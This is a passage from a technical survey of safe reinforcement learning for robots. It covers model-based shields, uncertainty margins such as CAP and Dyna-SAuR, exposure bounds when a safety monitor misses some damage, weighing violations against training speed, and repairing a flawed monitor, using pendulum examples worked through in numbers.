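Suppose the pendulum is at 5 degrees, moving outward at 0.3 rad/s, with the monitor that reads only the angle and raises its alarm at 11.7 degrees. The controller proposes an outward push lasting 0.05 seconds. According to the equations of motion, this would take the bar to 6.2 degrees and 0.52 rad/s, and the monitor would pass that state too. But if the shield keeps simulating, it finds that even a full inward push from there can't stop the bar from crossing 11.7 degrees about 0.23 seconds later. If the controller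 pushes inward from the start, the bar turns back at 6.7 degrees. The shield can therefore reject the outward push, even though it defines danger the same way as the monitor.

The shield has to simulate far enough ahead. In this example the bar crosses the limit during the sixth step, so a shield that simulates five steps would allow the push. With two possible pushes at each of six steps, there are only 64 sequences to try. A robot with six motors has far too many to try, and its designer may not have equations for its motion either.

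### Learning the model and the filter together

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* presents Dyna-SAuR, an algorithm that learns both the model and the filter. The designer supplies a definition of failure and a set of recorded steps.

Dyna-SAuR first trains seven neural networks on the recorded steps to predict the next state. Their predictions tend to differ more where there is less data. The algorithm treats a state and action as *certain* only if the uncertainty estimated from these differences is below a threshold.

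The filter then trains entirely inside the learned model, where its mistakes do no harm. It earns a reward of 1 for every simulated step that is both safe and certain. A step into failure or into an uncertain region ends the run with a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), or 100 with γ = 0.99. A run that lasts T steps before this happens has a return of

$$\frac{1-2\gamma^{T}}{1-\gamma}.$$

This value is zero for a run of 69 steps and approaches 100 for a run that never ends. The filter therefore learns to avoid both failure and the unknown for as long as possible.

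The filter divides the robot's available actions into permitted and forbidden ones, and replaces a forbidden proposal with the nearest permitted action. With a single motor and forces between −1 and 1, the filter outputs a number u, also between −1 and 1. If u is positive, the filter permits only forces of at least 2u − 1. For example, u = 0.75 permits forces of 0.5 or more, while u = 0.1 permits forces of −0.8 or more. A negative u sets an upper limit in the same way. A small penalty on the size of u discourages the filter from forbidding more than it needs to.

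The filter also has to work with future controllers, so in half of its simulated runs the proposals come from the latest controller with added noise, and in the other half they are pure noise. Many runs start shortly before an earlier simulated failure (10 to 50 steps before it in the CartPole task), because the filter may still be able to prevent the failure from there.

Finally, the controller trains with the filter in place, partly in the model and partly in the real environment. It receives a penalty for each correction, which is one of the ways described earlier to account for overrides in the learner's update. After 40,000 real steps, the algorithm adds the new data to its records and retrains the model. The region where the model is certain grows, so the next filter can be less restrictive.

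### Failures on CartPole and Walker

In the CartPole task, a cart has to carry an upright pole to a goal near the end of its track without tilting the pole past 24 degrees. Dyna-SAuR failed at most once in each of ten training runs and earned more reward than the two other safe methods. In the Walker task, a simulated two-legged robot with 17 state variables and six motors has to move forward while keeping its height and torso angle within limits. Dyna-SAuR earned about as much reward there as PPO-Lagrangian, a standard constrained learner. On both tasks, it had at least 100 times fewer failures than every other method, but its safety reduced its reward, since a model-based learner with no safety mechanism earned more.

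The failure counts leave out failures during the initial data collection. Dyna-SAuR needed 30,000 recorded steps for CartPole and 4 million for Walker, all collected by controllers with no safety constraints. This doesn't bias the comparison much, because each of the other methods received either the same data or the same number of uncounted practice steps. It matters more on a physical robot, which would have to run without a filter for 22 hours to collect 4 million steps at 50 steps a second. On Walker, performance also stopped improving after the early rounds, and the paper lists the slow growth of the certain region in high-dimensional problems as a limitation.

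### Gaps in the model

A filter like this is safe only if the model is accurate wherever its predictions are classed as certain. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* checks this for five successive models from one CartPole run, on two grids of 6,561 states with 32 actions per state. Every prediction classed as certain had an error below 0.01, and the models were also accurate well outside the regions classed as certain, so the rule was conservative. However, the grids cover only two slices of a four-dimensional state space, and there is no similar check for Walker.

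Agreement between the networks can also be misleading if the recorded data leave out some actions. Suppose the pendulum data come from a careful controller that always pushes inward when the bar leans. A network trained on these data sees no examples of an outward push on a leaning bar, and might ignore the action altogether. At 5 degrees and 0.3 rad/s, it would then predict that an outward push lowers z from 0.166 to 0.158, when the push actually raises it to 0.244, well past the limit of 0.204. All seven networks could make the same mistake, and their agreement would wrongly suggest that the prediction is reliable.

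The initial data for Dyna-SAuR reduce this risk, because a random action replaced every second action of the original controller. Walker needed so many steps because the filter has to identify a whole range of combined motor commands as safe in each state, which requires data that cover those combinations densely.

### How large a margin to add

Dyna-SAuR draws a line between certain and uncertain. An older approach charges for uncertainty in proportion to its size. Ma, Bastani and colleagues call their version CAP, for "conservative and adaptive penalty". In *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Bastani and colleagues, 2021), they add a multiple κ of the model's uncertainty u to the predicted cost c, and require

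$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(c(s_t,a_t)+\kappa\,u(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big]\le C.$$

Suppose the cost limit C is 10 and the robot has two routes. The model predicts a cost of 8 for the fast route, with a total uncertainty of 3, and a cost of 5 for the slow route, with an uncertainty of 1. With κ = 0, the controller may take the fast route, whose true cost could easily exceed the limit. With κ = 1, the fast route counts as 11 and the slow one as 6, so the controller may take only the slow route. With κ = 10, even the slow route counts as 15, so the controller may take neither.

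For systems with finitely many states and actions, Ma and colleagues prove that a policy that meets the stricter constraint also meets the real one, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

$$u(s,a)=\sqrt{\frac{|S|}{8\,n(s,a)}\ln\frac{4|S||A|}{\delta}},$$

scaled by a constant that depends on the costs. Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and n(s,a) is the number of times the learner has tried the action in that state. A slightly larger margin covers every policy tried during training. With 64 states, four actions and δ = 5%, u is about 8.9/√n, and falls to 0.1 only after some 8,000 tries of each action in each state. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a margin this wide may leave no permitted policy at all.

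They therefore use rougher measures of uncertainty in practice and let the observed cost set κ. After each episode with cost J, the update is

$$\kappa \leftarrow \max\{0,\ \kappa+\alpha\,(J-C)\}.$$

The margin widens when the controller exceeds its limit and narrows when the controller stays well below it. In 100 random gridworlds, adjusting the margin this way kept every policy within the cost limit during training and came close to the best possible reward. With κ fixed at zero, the learner eventually found the best policy but had the most violations along the way. Fixed values of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 led to more violations and less reward than the adjustable margin.

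Results were more mixed on two harder tasks, in which the half-cheetah robot had to keep its speed down and a racing car that steers from images had to avoid skidding. PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS are constrained learners that don't use a dynamics model.

| Task and cost limit | Method | Training episodes | Reward | Cost | Episodes over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, 152 | CAP | 100 | 1,456 | 144 | 1.7 |
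| | PPO-Lagrangian | 1,000 | 1,437 | 151 | 108 |
| | FOCOPS | 1,000 | 1,591 | 160 | 203 |
| Racing car, 0 | CAP | 200 | 21.7 | 0.4 | 93 |
| | PPO-Lagrangian | 1,000 | −3.2 | 0.0 | 101 |
| | FOCOPS | 1,000 | 23.4 | 0.8 | 581 |

On the half-cheetah, CAP needed a tenth of the experience and went over the limit in under 2% of its episodes, compared with 11% and 20% for the other two. On the racing car, it skidded in almost half of its episodes, still a lower share than for FOCOPS. PPO-Lagrangian avoided skidding but earned less reward than random driving. Ma and colleagues also tried fixed values of κ on both tasks. Values of 0 and 0.1 led to high costs and many violations, and 10 stopped the controller from learning the task.

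The automatic adjustment uses the recorded cost, so violations the monitor misses make the margin too narrow. If a monitor detects 75% of the half-cheetah's speeding, the update keeps narrowing the margin until the recorded cost is about 152, when the true cost is about 203. The uncertainty term doesn't correct for this, because it measures how well the model predicts motion, not whether the motion is safe.

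### A margin from recent prediction errors

Kwon, Topcu and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Safety through Adaptive Shielding*, deal with dynamics that change in ways the robot can't observe directly, such as a shift in mass or friction. Their model predicts the next state as a weighted sum of functions learned in advance:

$$\hat s_{t+1}=\sum_{i=1}^{k} b_i\,g_i(s_t,a_t).$$

When conditions change, the robot only has to recompute the weights b from recent steps, without retraining a network. For example, if the pendulum's motor lost half its force, the weights could soon reflect this, whereas a monitor with a fixed limit would keep using a limit that was now wrong.

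The shield first checks whether the robot is so far from danger that no single step could cause a violation. If it isn't, the shield samples several actions from the controller, predicts the next state for each, and computes

$$\text{score}=\nu(\text{predicted state})-2L\,\Gamma_t.$$

Here ν measures distance from danger, L limits how quickly ν can change, and Γ is a bound on the prediction error. The shield filters out actions whose score is too low. The simplest way to set Γ is to rank past prediction errors. With 99 errors and an accepted failure rate of 5%, Γ is the 95th smallest. If Γ is 4 cm and L is 1, the margin is 8 cm, so a predicted gap of 10 cm passes and one of 7 cm fails.

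A prediction error, unlike a false alarm, can be observed one step later whichever action the robot carried out, so the shield always has new data for Γ. But these data cover only the actions the shield let through.

Kwon and colleagues report that their shield led to significantly fewer violations than the methods they compared it with, including under conditions outside the training range, and added little computing time. But by default the shield predicts only one step ahead. On the pendulum, it would predict that the bar reaches 6.2 degrees, well short of the 11.7-degree limit, and allow the push that leads to failure.

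Kwon and colleagues rely on the training objective to reduce longer-term danger, and suggest looking further ahead in complex tasks. The objective adds a bonus for each action based on a safety score, roughly one minus the action's share of the expected future cost. That share depends on how often the controller takes the action. If it takes an action with a future cost of 10 in 1% of cases and one with a cost of 1 in the other 99%, the more dangerous action scores 0.91 and the milder one 0.09. They intend high scores for rare actions to encourage exploration, but in this case the bonus favours the more dangerous action.

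### Constraints that look further ahead

ATACOM, an earlier method for robots, has a similar limitation. It uses known dynamics to convert the controller's output into an action that doesn't violate a known constraint. According to *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (2024), ATACOM handles only constraints on single steps, so a robot may still get trapped between several moving objects. It also assumes that a feasible action always exists, but designing constraints that ensure this within a robot's motor limits remains an open problem.

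Günster, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace the fixed constraint with a learned prediction of all future violations, discounted and weighted by severity. This is a kind of safety critic, but the dynamics model shows directly which actions would raise the predicted risk. The method, D-ATACOM, learns both the mean μ of future violations and their standard deviation σ. It then limits the average over the worst cases:

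$$\mu(s)+\frac{\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{1-\alpha}\,\sigma(s)\le\delta,$$

where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable. The designer chooses the accepted risk, 1 − α. An accepted risk of 10% adds a margin of 1.75 standard deviations, 50% adds 0.80, and 90% adds only 0.20.

After tuning, Günster and colleagues set the accepted risk to 90% in two of their three tasks and 50% in the third, so the margin was small. Much of the caution probably came from the threshold δ, which falls when the observed cost exceeds a budget and rises when it doesn't, much as κ adjusts in CAP. When δ could adjust, the accepted risk mattered mainly early in training. The budget can also be too low. In a cart-and-pole task, a budget of 40 worked, but with a budget of 5 the controller balanced the pole where it started and never moved toward the goal.

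In a navigation task, a wheeled robot had to cross a room without hitting another robot that waved its arm. D-ATACOM was safer and more successful than the methods without a model, and only its controllers actively avoided collisions. In air hockey, a robot arm had to score goals without touching the sides of the table. D-ATACOM was safer there too, but it learned more slowly and ended with a lower reward because it did not properly strike pucks lying too close to the edge. These results come from 25 simulated training runs per task. Günster and colleagues note that training on a physical robot would still be difficult, since the method has to visit unsafe states to learn the constraint.

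### Better information or blocked actions

A model can help a learner by providing more information about the current state, without blocking any actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* compares this approach with a shield in six tasks where the agent can't observe the full state. Both use the same partial model, which lists the possible transitions but not their probabilities.

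The *state estimator* tracks the set of states the system could be in, given past actions and observations, and passes this set to the agent as an extra input. The shield uses the same set and allows only actions after which the agent can still avoid every bad state, whichever state in the set is the true one.

Only the shield made exploration safe. Agents with the state estimator alone still took unsafe actions while learning, and unshielded agents sometimes did so even after training. The shield also sped up learning more than the estimator did. The paper explains this with the example of an agent that can enter a dead end, a risky region or a useful region. At first the agent enters the useful region in only a third of its episodes, and it may take a long time to learn that the other two are worse. With a shield that blocks those two, it enters the useful region in every episode.

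The estimator describes what has already happened, but safety depends on what an action will lead to. On the pendulum, an estimator could use successive angles to work out the bar's velocity, which the angle-only monitor can't sense. The controller would still have to let the bar fall a few times to learn which velocities are dangerous. This comparison is the most direct evidence here that blocking actions helps more than extra information, but it doesn't show whether the same is true of Ro and colleagues' safety estimator, which masks actions and so works partly like a shield. The shield in this comparison also had a correct list of bad states, which an estimator trained on an incomplete monitor lacks.

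### When the definition of failure is wrong

All these methods tolerate some error in the dynamics model. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* proves that its shield still works if every transition probability is wrong, provided the model has the right set of possible transitions. If the only requirement is to avoid bad states, the model may even include transitions that can't happen. Suppose a robot slips on ice 10% of the time, but the model has it slipping 1% of the time. With either figure, the shield blocks any step that could slide the robot off a ledge. If the model leaves out slipping, the guarantee no longer applies. CAP and the conformal shield tolerate errors up to the size of their margins, and Dyna-SAuR avoids regions where it predicts errors.

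These proofs don't cover errors in the definition of failure, because they all assume the definition is correct. Two air hockey experiments by Günster and colleagues show how such errors differ from errors in the dynamics model. In the first, they added random disturbances and a damping force that D-ATACOM's model left out. The robot earned less reward but stayed about as safe, because it learned its constraint from violations that the simulator reported correctly. In the second, they gave the original ATACOM a constraint that didn't account for whether the robot could still prevent a violation. It was about as unsafe as an ordinary learner with no constraint.

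A shield with an incomplete list of failures still protects against the failures on the list. Whether a model or a margin can help with the others depends on how the list is wrong. If it describes a real danger too late, as the angle-only monitor does, a model can correct it by predicting further ahead. If it puts the boundary in slightly the wrong place, a margin can cover the difference. For example, lowering Yifru and Baheri's learned speed limit by 5% would have brought it below the true one. Their misplaced hazard would need a much larger margin. Its centre was about 0.6 units off and its radius was 0.4, so the designer would have to forbid a circle with a radius of 1.0, more than six times the hazard's area.

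Neither prediction nor a margin directly helps with a danger that isn't on the list of failures. Even if a model predicts perfectly that the robot will enter a dangerous state, the shield will allow the action because nothing marks that state as a failure. Avoiding states where the model is uncertain gives some protection at first. Dyna-SAuR's filter would keep the controller out of an unlisted danger as long as the model had no data from there. But the region where the model is certain grows with every round of training, and once it includes the danger, the filter lets the controller in. CAP's margin also shrinks as the model improves.

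A designer who suspects that the list is incomplete could stop the certain region from growing until someone has checked the new states. That would slow or prevent learning. In the CartPole task, the goal lay far outside the initial data, so the cart could never have reached it if the certain region had not grown.

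## Weighing violations against learning speed

A controller that avoids unfamiliar states may never reach its goal, but if it explores them, it will discover some dangers only by violating safety constraints. The number of violations necessary for learning depends on what the designer knows beforehand and on what fraction of violations the monitor reports.

In the worst case, an agent cannot make learning safe by being careful. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, describe the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which an agent has two untried actions, one with unlimited benefit and one with unlimited harm, and can only guess which is which. Without an extra assumption, the agent can identify unsafe actions only by trying them, so every method that guarantees safe learning needs one, such as a known constraint, an action that is always safe, or a mentor to ask.

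### What it costs to find the unsafe actions

If each violation does limited harm, the total harm from this search is limited too. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) considers a learner that chooses repeatedly from a fixed set of actions. Action a causes damage with probability μ_a each time it is chosen, and counts as unsafe if μ_a is above zero. The learner starts with every action on its list and removes an action the first time it causes damage.

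This rule never removes a safe action, and an unsafe one stays on the list for 1/μ_a tries on average. *Exposure* is the number of times the learner tries an unsafe action, whether or not harm follows. Its expected value is at most

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{exposure}] \le \sum_{a\ \text{unsafe}} \frac{1}{\mu_a}.$$

If three unsafe actions have damage probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01, the bound is 2 + 10 + 100 = 112 tries. Those tries cause damage three times, once per action. The third action accounts for most of the tries because it rarely causes damage, and it has a 37% chance of still being on the list after 100 tries.

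The learner also spends time on safe actions because it can't tell which ones are safe. If there are seven safe actions and the learner picks evenly from the list, Castellano and colleagues' bound on the expected time to find all three unsafe actions is about 1,270 tries.

The search is finite because a single instance of damage is enough to show that an action is unsafe. *Learning to be safe, in finite time* (Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada, 2020), an earlier version of the work, contrasts this with the search for the best action, where the number of tries spent on inferior actions grows without limit.

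### When the monitor misses some of the damage

Castellano and colleagues assume that the learner sees all damage. Their paper does not extend the bound to a monitor that misses some damage, but doing so takes only one more step of arithmetic. If the monitor reports a random share c of damage, the learner removes action a after each try with probability cμ_a, so the bound becomes 112/c. Each unsafe action causes damage 1/c times on average before the learner removes it, including the time the monitor reports it.

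| Share of damage reported, c | Bound on exposure | Average number of damages, three actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 149 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 224 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 1,120 | 30 |

Random misses thus make the search longer and more harmful, but it still ends. If misses are systematic, so that the share of damage that the monitor reports differs between actions, each term in the sum becomes 1/(c_a μ_a), which is infinite when the monitor never reports damage from action a. If it never reports damage from the first action, the learner keeps that action on the list and suffers damage on every second try for as long as training lasts.

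False alarms also break the rule. A monitor that raises a false alarm on 1% of tries will remove a safe action after 100 tries on average. Castellano and colleagues have a second rule that can cope with this, although they designed it for actions that may cause a little damage. The designer accepts a damage probability of up to m, and the learner removes an action only when a statistical test shows that it probably exceeds m. The test has a slack ε and an error rate α. An action with a damage probability of m − ε or less has at most a chance α of ever being removed, and the expected number of tries before the learner removes an unsafe action is at most

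$$1+\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{\mathrm{kl}(m,\,m-\varepsilon)}, \qquad \mathrm{kl}(p,q)=p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

With m = 0.1, ε = 0.05 and α = 5%, this comes to 146 tries per unsafe action. Raising α to 20% lowers the number to 79, but the learner may lose a fifth of the safe actions. Raising ε to 0.09 instead lowers the number to 22, but the test protects only actions that cause damage at most 1% of the time. A simulation with 1,000 actions showed the same trade-off.

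If the test uses alarms instead of damage, the designer has to set m above the false-alarm rate. As a result, any danger that raises the alarm less often than m also stays on the list.

### When the damage comes later

In a sequential task, an action may do no harm itself but lead to an unrecoverable state. Castellano and colleagues extend their rule to also mark an action as unsafe if it leads to a state where every action is already marked, as the binary critic described earlier does.

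The learner therefore has to work backwards from the damage. In the toy spaceship example, if the ship has two actions in the unrecoverable state 4, the learner must crash with both before it can mark the action that leads there. The longer the delay, the more failures it needs. Castellano and colleagues call the longest delay between an unsafe action and the damage it can cause the *lag* L, and prove that

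$$\mathbb{E}[\text{exposure}] \le (L+1)\,\frac{|S||A|}{\rho}\,\ln\big(|S||A|+1\big),$$

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and ρ is a lower limit on the non-zero transition probabilities. With 64 states, four actions and ρ = 0.1, the bound is about 14,200 without a lag and 85,200 with a lag of five steps. Castellano and colleagues call the bound loose, so the sixfold increase is more informative than either number. The proof also lets the learner try any action in any state it likes, which is easy in a simulator but not on a robot.

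A late alarm has the same effect as a longer lag, so a monitor that warned earlier than the angle-only pendulum monitor could reduce exposure even if it didn't detect more falls.

Castellano and colleagues also tested whether finding the unsafe actions first makes a task easier to learn. A simulated robot had to cross a square room with an obstacle in the middle. One learner could choose only actions that an earlier search had not marked as unsafe, and the other was an ordinary Q-learner. In 100 test runs, the first learner always reached the goal, usually in fewer steps. The ordinary learner reached it in 49, whether it had trained for 20,000 or 50,000 episodes.

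However, the earlier search took 2 million episodes of random driving, each of which ended after 100 steps or at the first collision. The search isn't worth running for a single task, but it could be for many tasks in the same room, because the marks don't depend on the reward.

### Learning without any unsafe visits

*Safe-Support Q-Learning* (Lim, Jeong and Lee, 2026) sets a stricter requirement, that the learner should visit no unsafe states during training. A separate *behaviour policy*, which must already be safe, chooses all the training actions. It can be poor at the task, but it must be random enough to try varied actions within the safe region. The designer can build it from an existing controller or train it on recordings that contain no unsafe states. With recordings, the learner trains only on the recorded steps, because a policy that imitates safe data may still enter unsafe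 states when it acts.

A learner that never sees an unsafe outcome can easily overestimate an action it has never tried. Lim and colleagues therefore replace the maximum in the Q-learning update with an average that gives little weight to actions the behaviour policy rarely takes:

$$r+\gamma\lambda\ln\sum_{a'}\pi_b(a'\mid s')\,e^{Q(s',a')/\lambda}.$$

Here π_b is the behaviour policy, slightly smoothed so that no action has zero probability, and λ sets how strongly the learner sticks to it. Suppose the behaviour policy takes one action 99% of the time, with an estimated value of 6. The other action is untried, with a smoothed probability of 1% and a value mistakenly estimated at 10. An ordinary update would use the 10, while this one uses 6.43 when λ = 1.

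A controller can still be unsafe even if its training was safe. The trained controller chooses each action with a probability proportional to the same terms, so in this example it would still take the untried action 36% of the time. With λ = 4, that falls to about 3%, but the controller also stays closer to the behaviour policy even where that policy is mediocre.

Lim and colleagues tested the method on two small tasks, crossing a frozen lake with holes and balancing a pole on a cart, with five training runs per setting. On the lake, the method learned a better policy than the behaviour policy and learned faster than ordinary Q-learning on the same safe data. It did well in four of the six pole-balancing settings. In the two most restricted ones, it performed poorly and was too cautious, which Lim and colleagues attribute to an imperfect estimate of the behaviour policy.

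To reduce violations during training, the method assumes that part of the safety problem is already solved. An incomplete monitor can't satisfy that assumption. Suppose a designer uses one to filter unsafe steps out of 100,000 recorded steps, of which 1% are unsafe. If the monitor misses a quarter of the unsafe steps, 250 stay in the "safe" data, and the behaviour policy learns to imitate them.

Strict safety can also stop learning altogether. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (2024) proves that this happens when a learner can't find out whether any better action is safe by taking the actions it already knows to be safe. A learner that must satisfy the constraint in every round then loses at least a fixed amount of reward per round, however long it runs.

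Liaw and Plaut avoid this by assuming that similar situations have similar outcomes. If the outcome can worsen by at most 2 units for each unit of distance from a situation known to be good, acting at a distance of 0.1 can lose at most 0.2. The learner can therefore explore outward in small steps and do nothing in situations that are too unfamiliar. But it learns nothing when it doesn't act, and Liaw and Plaut prove that if every situation it meets is far from the known one, no algorithm can guarantee that its average loss shrinks to zero. The assumption is least plausible at a sharp boundary, such as the edge of a platform, where one small step can turn a good outcome into a fall.

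### When fewer violations speed up learning

A violation often wastes the rest of an episode. Suppose a complete attempt at a task takes 200 steps, and the controller falls at step 50 in four out of five attempts. Five attempts then take 400 steps and include only one complete run. If the controller needs 1,000 complete runs, preventing the falls cuts training from 400,000 steps to 200,000. On a physical robot, the reset can take longer than the lost steps. If the robot acts 50 times a second, a two-minute reset after each fall takes as long as another 6,000 steps.

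Blocking dangerous actions also leaves the controller fewer actions to search. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains an agent in a grid where an adversary tries to catch it. The shield guards against the adversary's worst-case behaviour, so the agent can focus on learning its task rather than how to avoid capture. This may matter most when data are scarce. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where the learner has only a fixed set of recordings, a shield helped most with small datasets, and the worst runs with it were better than the average run without it. Shielding also sped up learning in the comparison with a state estimator described earlier.

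A good initial estimate of the risks can have the same effect, but the designer still has to choose a suitable threshold. In *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), an agent that overestimated the risk near an unsafe state kept an extra cell away from it. An agent with a more accurate estimate regularly moved right next to the unsafe state and could slip into it. When the accepted risk was only 0.33%, the agent with the accurate estimate almost never entered unsafe states and learned faster than in any other set-up.

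All of these methods used a correct definition of danger, so their results may not hold for an estimator trained on a monitor that misses violations.

### When fewer violations slow learning down

A false alarm can close off the route to the goal. Suppose a route takes 20 actions and an estimator permanently blocks a random 5% of safe actions. The chance that the whole route stays open is 0.95^20, or 36%. If the false alarms instead vary randomly from visit to visit, the controller will sometimes get through, but it will reach the goal less often and so learn more slowly.

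Generalising from failures makes it more likely that safe actions will be blocked. The elimination rule needs observed damage from every unsafe action, whereas an estimator can apply one failure to many similar states. This is the estimator's main advantage, but some of those states may be safe. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) reports this problem in a shield that learns a model of the system during training and treats similar situations alike. With little data, the standard algorithm for learning the model often classified safe actions as unsafe, so the shield blocked exploration that the agent needed.

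Waga and colleagues changed their algorithm to treat situations as similar only if a long enough stretch of experience supports it, and changed the shield to allow untried actions. The resulting shield significantly reduced undesired events during training and often improved the final controller. Allowing untried actions means accepting some violations that a more cautious shield would have prevented.

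A relative threshold is another way to avoid blocking too much. The shield in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares each option's risk with that of the safest one, so it always leaves at least one option open. An option is allowed if

$$\delta \times \text{its risk} \le \text{the lowest risk available}.$$

If the safest option has a risk of 2% and δ is 0.5, the shield allows risks of up to 4%.

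This rule could fail badly if the definition of danger is incomplete. Suppose one option leads to a hazard that the definition omits, so the option's calculated risk is zero. The lowest available risk is then zero, so the shield blocks every option with a calculated risk above zero, including the one with a 2% risk, and leaves the hazardous option available.

Larger experiments also show a tension between speed and safety. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, a set of simulated robot tasks, measured how quickly four constrained learners earned reward and how far they exceeded their cost limit along the way. For the second measure, they used

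$$\frac{1}{d\,(T_1-T_0)}\int_{T_0}^{T_1}\max\big(C(t)-d,\,0\big)\,dt,$$

where C(t) is the cost per episode after t training steps and d is the limit. A result of 0.5 means that the average excess during training was half the limit.

The learner P3O had the highest average learning speed across the eight tasks, and also the largest excess on every task but one. On a task in which a humanoid robot had to obey a speed limit, three of the four learners exceeded the cost limit during training. All four met the cost limit at the end, so a table of final results would not have shown the earlier violations.

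The comparison doesn't prove that violations make learning faster, because the four algorithms differ in other ways. In a separate test, Tomilin and colleagues varied the limit for a single algorithm. Lowering it from 25 to 15 reduced reward considerably more than raising it from 25 to 35 increased it. A designer who already has a strict limit should therefore expect to lose a lot of reward by tightening it further, whether they set it by hand or let a margin such as CAP's κ adjust to it.

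### Putting a price on a violation

When an estimator reduces violations but slows learning, whether it is worth using depends on how much a violation costs. If it prevents ΔV violations and needs ΔN more training steps, it pays when

$$\text{cost of one violation} > \frac{\Delta N}{\Delta V}\times\text{cost of one step}.$$

Suppose an estimator cuts violations from 100 to 63, the 37% reduction that Ro and colleagues report, but needs 200,000 more steps. The extra steps are hypothetical, since their own learner converged faster. This works out to about 5,400 extra steps for each violation avoided, so the estimator is worth using if avoiding one violation matters more than saving 5,400 steps.

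At 50 steps a second, that is 108 seconds of robot time. A fall loses more time than that if resetting the robot takes two minutes, and far more if it breaks a motor. In a simulator, where a violation only requires a restart, the estimator isn't worth its extra steps unless the designer wants to test it for later use on a robot.

The calculation should include the time spent building the estimator. If it needs ten hours of human labelling, and an hour of a person's time is worth as much as an hour of robot time, that adds the equivalent of 1.8 million steps. The break-even then rises to about 54,000 steps, or 18 minutes of robot time, per violation. If violations differ in severity, the designer should add up the harm they cause instead of counting them, since an estimator that prevents 37 minor bumps may do less good than one that prevents a single serious crash.

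The rule also compares only two ways of training. If one violation could kill someone, any reduction in violations justifies the extra training steps, but the remaining 63 are a reason not to train on the real system at all.

Papadopoulos and Vouros use a related measure, the safety gained per unit of reward lost. Their averages for SafeQIL and SAC give a ratio of about 0.7 in the task of reaching goals among hazards and 90 in the task of pushing an object. The second figure is high mainly because SAC earned very little reward on that task, so there was little to lose. Such a ratio can rank methods on one task, but judging whether the added safety justifies the lost reward also requires deciding how much reward avoiding a violation is worth.

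### Testing a claim that an estimator helps

Weighing violations against learning speed requires an accurate count of violations, which has to come from the true state and not from the monitor. Suppose a controller without an estimator causes 100 violations that the monitor detects and 20 that it misses. With an estimator, it causes 63 that the monitor detects and 57 that it misses. Alarms fall by 37%, but the total stays at 120 violations. Learning from the alarms of a monitor that misses violations makes such a shift quite likely.

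The comparison should also give each learner the same number of training steps, rather than the same number of episodes. If violations end an unsafe learner's episodes after 50 steps and a safe learner's episodes last 200, then 1,000 episodes give the safe learner four times as much experience. The step count should include any practice phase, recorded data or earlier search, such as the 2 million episodes in Castellano and colleagues' experiment. Plotting return and true violations against total steps shows what each learner achieves with equal experience and how many extra steps the estimator needs.

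A single training run gives little evidence of how well an algorithm performs. Tomilin and colleagues trained eight algorithms on each of eight tasks, using 20 random seeds, and measured the uncertainty in the average final reward and cost. The 95% confidence interval was about ±90% of the average with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five, so a 37% difference measured with three seeds could easily be due to chance. On the hardest tasks, the interval was still about ±30% with ten seeds. A narrow interval from a few seeds can also be misleading. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to have similar results.

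The learner without an estimator should be tuned as carefully as the one with it. In one of Tomilin and colleagues' tasks, changing an ordinary setting that limits the size of policy updates raised the reward of three algorithms from between 25 and 34 to about 81, putting them ahead of an algorithm that had previously beaten them.

A second baseline should use the original monitor with a stricter threshold and no estimator. An estimator that flags more states than the monitor will usually prevent some violations, but so will a lower alarm threshold, which needs no training. For a fair comparison, the designer can adjust the threshold until both block the same share of safe actions. On the pendulum, an estimator that receives the velocity should prevent more violations than any threshold on the angle. If the estimator prevents 37 violations in this comparison and the stricter monitor prevents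 35, the designer can use the lower threshold instead of the estimator.

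## Rechecking and repairing the monitor

Whichever monitor or estimator the designer chooses, an audit or an accident will probably reveal an unsafe state that it missed. Adding that state to the training data is rarely enough, because it usually belongs to a whole region of missed states, and the learner has already trained on the wrong labels.

Suppose an audit finds that the angle-only monitor classified a bar at 5 degrees, moving outward at 0.6 rad/s, as safe, and the bar then fell. Engineers should save the whole run, including the sensor readings, the proposed and executed actions, and the versions of the controller, monitor and estimator. They can then reset a simulated bar to that state several times, with new sensor noise each time, to see whether the miss recurs. Replaying the recorded readings would not show this, because a monitor without randomness always produces the same output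 from the same readings.

If the miss recurs, the next step is to search the simulator for similar states. Engineers can hold the angle fixed and raise the velocity until a full inward push no longer saves the bar. According to the small-angle equation, this limit is 0.78 rad/s when the bar is upright, 0.45 rad/s at 5 degrees and 0.11 rad/s at 10 degrees. The monitor flags none of these three states, and the limit falls steadily as the angle grows, so the monitor needs a velocity reading. A repair that flagged only the recorded state would still miss almost all the similar ones.

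The learner's stored experience also needs repair. If 0.5% of a million-step buffer lies in the missed region, 5,000 steps are wrongly labeled "safe", far more than the few dozen correct labels from the investigation. Engineers can relabel the stored steps with the repaired monitor before training continues.

### Repair from counterexamples

*Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (Boetius and Leue, 2024) presents an algorithm that searches for failures and uses them to repair a controller already known to be unsafe, along with a safety critic. Boetius and Leue assume that violations during the repair happen in a simulator, where they do no harm.

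The designer supplies a function c(s) that is at least zero in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The critic learns the lowest value of c in the run that follows from a starting state:

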